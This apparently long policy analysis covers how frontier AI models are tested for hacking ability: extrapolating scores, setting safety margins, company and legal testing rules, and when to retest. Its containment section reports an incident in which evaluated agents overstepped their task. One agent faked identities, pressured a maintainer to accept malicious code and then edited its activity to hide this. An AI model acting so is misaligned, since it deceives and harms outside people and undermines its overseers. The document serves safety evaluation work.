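Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens per task and 30% with 50 million, as in AISI's illustration, and the capability threshold is 40%. The evaluator wants to know what budget would take the model over it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites several studies in which accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used. On that assumption:

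slope = (30 − 5) / log<sub>10</sub>(50/2) = 17.9 points per tenfold increase

budget at the threshold = 50 million × 10<sup>10/17.9</sup> ≈ 180 million tokens

An attacker would need 3.6 times the tested budget. If AISI's average of $10 for a 50-million-token run applied here, each attempt would cost about $36, so the 10-point gap offers almost no protection.

The straight line can't hold everywhere, because a success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. Extended far enough, this line gives a negative score below about 1 million tokens and passes 100% at about 410 billion. The real curve has to bend somewhere, and where it bends matters a great deal. An S-shaped curve is the usual alternative, and both Epoch AI and Zhang and colleagues used one for training compute. Here are four curves that all pass exactly through the two measured scores:

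| Assumed shape | Score at 100 million tokens | Score at 500 million | Reaches 40% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 35% | 48% | 180 million |
| S-curve rising to 100% | 40% | 66% | 98 million |
| S-curve levelling off at 45% | 35% | 42% | 250 million |
| S-curve levelling off at 38% | 34% | 37% | never |

A bend in the curve can help or hurt the defender. For example, an S-curve that rises to 100% is steepest in the middle, so it crosses the threshold sooner than the straight line. With only two scores, the evaluator can't tell which shape the curve has, but can look for a bend in the full record of when each run succeeded.

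Sampling error widens the range further. If the 30% comes from 100 independent tasks with one run each, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 21% to 39%. With the same straight line and 5% starting score, the crossing would be at 55 million tokens if the true score is 39% and at 2.3 billion if it is 21%. With 400 tasks, the range would narrow to between 91 million and 490 million.

An evaluator in this position should run the longer test. At the same price per token, a hundred runs of 200 million tokens would cost at most $4,000 and would provide a measurement at the budget in question instead of a guess. The evaluator should extrapolate only for budgets they can't afford or don't have time to test, and even then should base the margin on the high end of the plausible range.

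Extrapolating from easy benchmarks has produced some absurd results. When Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to the scores of Minerva, a mathematics model, the fit implied that fine-tuning plus majority voting improved scores as much as using 1.2 million times more training compute. They took this as a sign that the linear fit was wrong.

### Why separate gains don't simply add up

Suppose the evaluator also fine-tunes the model, and its score with 2 million tokens rises from 5% to 15%. Fine-tuning may not add the same 10 points at 50 million tokens, so adding them to the 30% measured there, which would put the model at the 40% threshold, could give the wrong estimate.

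But the fine-tuning and the longer runs may solve many of the same tasks. Out of 100 tasks, the extra tokens brought in 25 that the model had failed with the small budget, and fine-tuning brought in 10. If 8 of those 10 are among the 25, the two together solve only:

5 + 25 + 10 − 8 = 32 tasks

This would happen if fine-tuning mainly taught the model to waste fewer tokens. With a large budget, the model would have reached the same answers without fine-tuning.

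Multiplying compute-equivalent gains has the same problem. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined enhancements usually yield much less than the product of their separate gains, though they had too little data to check. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate already includes the benefit of longer thinking, so adding a separate allowance for larger token budgets counts part of that benefit twice.

Combining methods can also raise a score by more than the sum of their separate gains. In the TTT-Discover tests on GPU code, weight updates barely helped unless new attempts also built on earlier ones. A margin set by adding up separate gains can therefore be too small as well as too large. The evaluator needs to test, at least once, the full combination of methods that the specified actor could afford.

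### Where adaptation can break the inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* sets out an inability argument for hacking as a chain of claims, each resting on the ones below it. Adaptation after release can break it at every step:

1. **The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, from familiar or novel attacks.** The template relies on tests for familiar attacks. For novel ones, it relies on monitoring after release and an emergency plan to take the model offline. Neither works for open weights.
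2. **The developer has identified the easiest ways to cause harm.** Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical person with no hacking expertise finding flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with the easiest cases, harder ones shouldn't be a concern. A shared scaffold, or an agent that does the fine-tuning, can make a different case the easiest.
3. **The test tasks stand in for the real attack.** The template uses hacking exercises with a hidden flag and compares the model with people at different skill levels. A model that someone has trained on one particular target may do far better there than any general set of exercises would suggest.
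4. **The model scores below the level that would matter.** This depends on the token budget and the number of attempts.
5. **The testers brought out the model's full relevant ability.** They must rule out both ordinary lack of effort and deliberate underperformance by the model. Other people may know better methods and keep them private, and a state may have a secret collection of software flaws to train on.

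The template's remedy for both problems in the last step is a sufficiently conservative capability threshold. The whole argument therefore depends on the safety margin, but the template does not give a number for it.

The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and suggests that later versions attach probabilities, which could change how convincing the argument looks. A developer that was 95% sure of each of the five claims, given that the others held, could be only 77% sure of all five.

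### Whether tests can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart, of MIRI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on a model's capabilities and cannot rule out higher capability. Their reason is that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the best elicitation method. More training, a new scaffold or a different way of using the model might turn any failure into a success. A model can also learn during use, so one that narrowly fails at every part of an attack in testing might pick up what it lacks while working on a real target.

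Another objection to safety margins is that they depend on warning signs appearing well before the dangerous ability does. The gap may be smaller than expected, or the two may arrive together. A better elicitation method could improve the model's performance on the easy tasks and the dangerous ones simultaneously, and the developer would lose the whole margin at once.

Their argument is hard to dispute as a claim about everything a model could ever do, but a release decision needs a narrower claim. The developer has to show that a particular kind of actor, with a stated budget and level of access, is unlikely to push the model past the threshold before a stated date. Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this. They write that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the abilities that people can elicit, and that testers with better access than the attackers could in principle find those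 abilities first.

This reply is reasonable when the model is hosted, the actor is a criminal group with $50,000, and a new test is due in three months, because the developer can outspend the group and correct a mistake. It is much weaker for open weights, where the actor could be anyone and has no time limit. It also doesn't cover a model that pursues its own aims, since such a model might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

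### When no margin is left

The Zero Energy results that AISI published in December 2026 left almost nothing to extrapolate, because GPT-6 Astra broke into the simulated network on all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin reported that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

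If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. The real rate on this network is probably above 78%, so no plausible safety margin would keep the model below a 40% threshold. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, so a small budget wouldn't stop many attackers.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on the same network, which would have suggested an enormous margin in score points alone, but the next model tested, GPT-6 Astra, left no margin. A zero on one very hard task shows only that the model hasn't completed it, so an evaluator also needs easier tasks or measures of partial progress to see how close it came. A perfect score is just as uninformative, because it doesn't show how much harder a target the model could handle.

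The result is limited evidence about real attacks because the network had no security team watching it and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports. Irregular separately assessed GPT-6 Astra and found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. A developer might still make an inability argument about those targets, but it can't plausibly make one about ordinary company networks.

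Constantin reports that AISI's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch and released it anyway, so its case for release had to rest on safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI pointed to training that makes the model harder to trick into helping, monitoring, and internal and external attempts to bypass the protections. AISI switched off the hacking safeguards for its test, so its results don't show how well those safeguards work.

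Safeguards need their own tests, and attackers can adapt to them too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent twenty would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also looks for misuse across conversations and makes the model more cautious with high-risk accounts, and these measures have to catch attackers who keep trying.

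None of them would protect a stolen copy, so against thieves the case for safety depends on how well OpenAI secures the weights.

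## What policies and laws require, and when to repeat the tests

Developers have written most of the rules on dangerous capability testing themselves. The EU's code of practice sets the most detailed outside expectations, while American state laws mainly require large developers to publish their own frameworks. Under these rules, the developer chooses the token budget and the size of the safety margin.

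### What the company policies and the EU code require

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has the clearest company wording on elicitation. OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that hardly ever refuses. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI regards a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", but doesn't estimate how much higher the ceiling might be. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way, so the wording may change.

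Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation. The chapter lists test-time compute, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning among the things testers should adjust. It also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but each company decides how large that margin should be.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its safety margin to the testing schedule. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets their "alert threshold" low enough to give notice before a model could reach a dangerous level between two rounds of tests. Testers give the model scaffolding and other enhancements that people are likely to add.

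The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, relies on regular Risk Reports. These must include each model's capability evaluations and results, but the rules don't specify how much effort to put into elicitation, whether to test a refusal-free or fine-tuned version, or what margin to keep. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

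None of these provisions explicitly covers test-time weight updates. Anthropic's closest provision is a recommendation that developers show even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights", but this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. OpenAI and the EU code mention fine-tuning, which could include training on a single target, but a developer could reasonably claim to have complied after fine-tuning once on general hacking exercises.

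| Rule | Elicitation and test versions | Safety margin | New test, report or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Evaluations required, method left open | No figure | Risk Report every 3–6 months; extra analysis for significantly more capable models |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Best scaffolds, almost no refusals, fine-tuning before an open release | Score treated as a lower bound, no figure | After significant changes to a model or its deployment |
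| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 text | Scaffolding and other enhancements | Alert threshold below the dangerous level | Regular early warning tests |
| EU code, safety chapter | State-of-the-art methods that at least match relevant attackers | Required, size left open | After material changes; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Left to the developer's framework | Left to the framework | Report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
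| New York, RAISE Act | Left to the developer's framework | Left to the framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Left to the developer's framework | Left to the framework | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

### What the state laws add

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with what they publish. This makes a published promise about elicitation legally binding, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

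Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The computing total used to classify a model as a frontier model includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but only if the developer does that training itself. The original developer doesn't have to test a released model again if someone else trains it to attack networks.

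The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, but would have little to check against if the company had promised only "appropriate" elicitation.

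Companies may also keep their legal commitments in a different document from their voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with legal definitions in separate compliance documents. Someone who wants to know which testing promises are enforceable therefore has to read both kinds of document.

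In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

### The fixed triggers that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level.

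Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger for repeating tests and added another for six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of these improvements. The six-month rule directly addressed the problem of models becoming more capable after training.

Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

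The old triggers were easier for an outsider to check, since anyone can tell whether six months have passed. But they could require a full assessment when little had changed, or miss a scaffold that doubled a model's score in a week. The new system can respond faster, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement of what is significant.

Anthropic's reporting rules may also leave a gap for models already on the market. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If someone publishes a powerful scaffold the day after the first report's cutoff, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report has to take it into account. Anthropic can test sooner, but the extra analyses are triggered by deploying a model or by a new finding about an internal model, and a better scaffold for an existing public model doesn't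 clearly count as either.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so a reader has to check which one applied when the company ran a test.

### How practice compares

Developers have gone furthest in removing refusals. In 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its published report on the model, described extra training to create "helpful-only" versions for capability tests. Anthropic tested helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4 the same year.

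Newer reports don't always make clear how completely testers removed a model's safeguards. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra achieved its perfect ExploitBench score without production safeguards. These can include classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. Switching off classifiers doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training, so a report should state whether the testers dealt with both.

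Reporting of token budgets is much worse. Most of the benchmark sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave none. AISI's tests with 50 million and 100 million tokens are far more informative because they show the limit and whether performance was still rising near it.

Fine-tuning in the dangerous domain is still the least common of these practices in published tests. OpenAI did it for gpt-oss, which fits its rule about releasing weights. That rule doesn't cover stolen weights, which matter because a thief could fine-tune a closed model just as freely.

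One outside review suggests that safety still depends largely on models being unable to do harm. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training.

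METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review concerned misalignment, so we can't infer from it whether Anthropic's tests for hacking or biology were strong enough. But it does mean that the case for low risk won't hold for long, because every new model and every improvement in elicitation weakens the part of the argument that METR found most convincing.

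METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers models that cross its threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

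### What a test report has to state

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include whether the test tasks are a good stand-in for the real danger and whether the testers elicited the model well enough. For a reader trying to judge a capability ceiling, a report needs to state:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and how the testers removed refusals and filters;
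- the token budget and number of attempts, whether the count includes cached tokens, and whether the score was still rising at the end;
- the scaffold, tools, internet access and feedback signal, and which tasks the testers used to develop them;
- any weight updates, with the data, number of steps and cost;
- the actor whose access, budget and skill the test represents, and what that actor could do that the testers didn't try;
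- the capability threshold, the safety margin, and the events that would make the result out of date.

Suppose a company reports only that its model scored 30% on a set of hacking tasks. A more useful report might read: "A non-refusing version solved 30% of 400 held-out tasks in one attempt each, with 50 million tokens per task. The score was rising by 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens. We did not update the weights. The test represents a criminal group with $50,000 and no access to the weights." From this, a reader can see that the estimate does not cover a state with a stolen copy, and that the criminal group might do better with more tokens.

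*Frontier Lag* shows that academic papers rarely report even basic details of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of those they could read in full gave the date of the test. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether the testers had switched the reasoning on. In the abstracts, where many readers stop, the figure was 2.2%.

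The papers also tended to test models well behind the best available. The median lag was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Part of this lag may come from estimating missing test dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median lag was 3.52 points. About half of all the papers drew conclusions in their abstracts about "AI" in general rather than about the models they tested.

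These figures describe academic papers, many of them on medicine, law or education, so they can't show how often developers' own reports omit the same details. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun the tests to see which conclusions would change, but their arithmetic shows why several small omissions matter. If each of nine choices, such as the tools or the scaffold, brings out 95% of what a better choice would, and the losses are independent, the test captures only 63% of the model's ability. At 90% each, it captures 39%. They propose a 13-item checklist, which journals could enforce and funders could require of grantees.

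### When to repeat the tests

An old result stops being useful when an actor can do something the evaluator assumed was impossible or too expensive. The evaluator can list those events in advance:

| Event | What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new elicitation method appears | Every actor who can use it may get a higher score | The new method on held-out tasks, then the full test if the score rises |
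| Adaptation gets cheaper | Poorer actors can afford methods already tested | The cost calculation, with longer runs if the old ones stopped too early |
| A fine-tuning service opens | Customers can update weights | Fine-tuning through the service itself, before it opens |
| The developer releases the weights | Anyone can use every method, indefinitely | All the tests, before release |
| Someone steals the weights | The thief escapes the provider's monitoring | Any weight-update and fine-tuning tests not yet done, immediately |
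| A deployed model keeps learning | The tested version is no longer the one in use | Tests on saved versions at regular intervals |

Some of these triggers already appear in the rules. OpenAI's framework gives enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as examples of changes that can make an earlier assessment inapplicable. The EU code refers to further training, new tools and more computation at the time of use, as well as to better evaluation methods. A fall in cost is harder to find in these provisions, though it may be the easiest trigger to calculate:

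price trigger = cost of crossing the threshold / actor's budget

In the invented hacking test, the cheapest way past the 50% threshold was a feedback loop costing $15,000, and the lone criminal had $5,000. A threefold fall in price would therefore let the criminal cross the threshold. The evaluator can record that trigger in the report and watch prices. If most of the $15,000 went on developing the scaffold, the price could fall that far suddenly, when someone publishes the scaffold for free.

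Deciding whether to repeat the tests for a new adaptation method takes judgement, since researchers publish many methods and most will add little. A quick test on a few dozen tasks can rule out a weak method, provided the tasks suit it. If the method raises the score, the evaluator should add the gain to the measured result and keep a margin above that total for methods that nobody has found yet.

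Models that keep learning are the hardest case because there may be no obvious time to test them. The developer could save a version every week and run it on a fixed set of safe tasks related to the dangerous capability. With 400 tasks and a score near 30%, a difference of more than about 6 points between two versions is unlikely to be chance and would justify running the full test. If each customer's copy learns separately, the developer can test only a sample, which may miss a copy that a customer is deliberately training for an attack. The developer also needs to be able to return a model to an earlier version.

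Testing on a fixed schedule is simpler and catches small improvements that add up without any one of them triggering a test. It also doesn't depend on the developer noticing an event or admitting that it matters. But six months is a long gap between tests. At AISI's newer doubling times for hacking (40 to 50 days with the larger token budget), the time horizon of the best models would grow 12- to 23-fold in that time. That growth comes mostly from new models, so the ceiling of a fixed set of weights should rise more slowly.

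OpenAI's Astra model shows how little time a developer may have. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before from evaluations of the previous few days. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 2 September OpenAI had determined that the model had reached that level. A quarterly test could have missed both dates.

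It is sensible to repeat the tests after any of the events above, and at a fixed interval if none occurs. Three months seems reasonable for a hosted model near a threshold, and six months for one well below it. For open-weight models, later tests can still be used to warn defenders about what the model can now do.

### Why strong tests need containment

Better elicitation also makes the test more dangerous. Evaluators remove refusals, provide tools and let the model keep trying for days, and these are the conditions under which a capable agent is most likely to cause damage outside the test.

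This happened at AISI in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

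In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

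AISI's security team noticed the agent only because it was sending data through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation.

The incident also affected the quality of the test. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. Runs that share information aren't independent, so the usual calculations of success rates and margins of error don't apply.

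AISI identified several contributing causes. It had misconfigured some prompts, so that agents wrongly believed they could solve the task only by going outside its intended scope. It also hadn't told them how they were allowed to use the internet or that they shouldn't deceive people. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real.

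Instructions alone wouldn't have been enough, as a separate incident at Irregular shows. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The target's invented name happened to match a real web address. One model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and used login details it found there.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its own incident. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In a later analysis, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

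Out-of-bounds attempts are a greater risk when the test updates the model's weights. A search like TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts on one problem, so if one attempt in a thousand went out of bounds, the evaluator would have to catch about 26 incidents. If one of those attempts also captured the flag, the next weight update would make the same behaviour more likely. Live monitoring therefore has to stop an out-of-bounds attempt before the training program rewards it. The evaluator also has to protect or delete the resulting adapter, which may be more dangerous than the model the developer plans to release.

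Containment can lower the measured score if it takes away something a real attacker on the open internet would have. Evaluators can reduce this effect by copying useful software, documentation and websites into the closed network, and by opening specific outside connections only when the task needs them. They should then report which resources were still missing.
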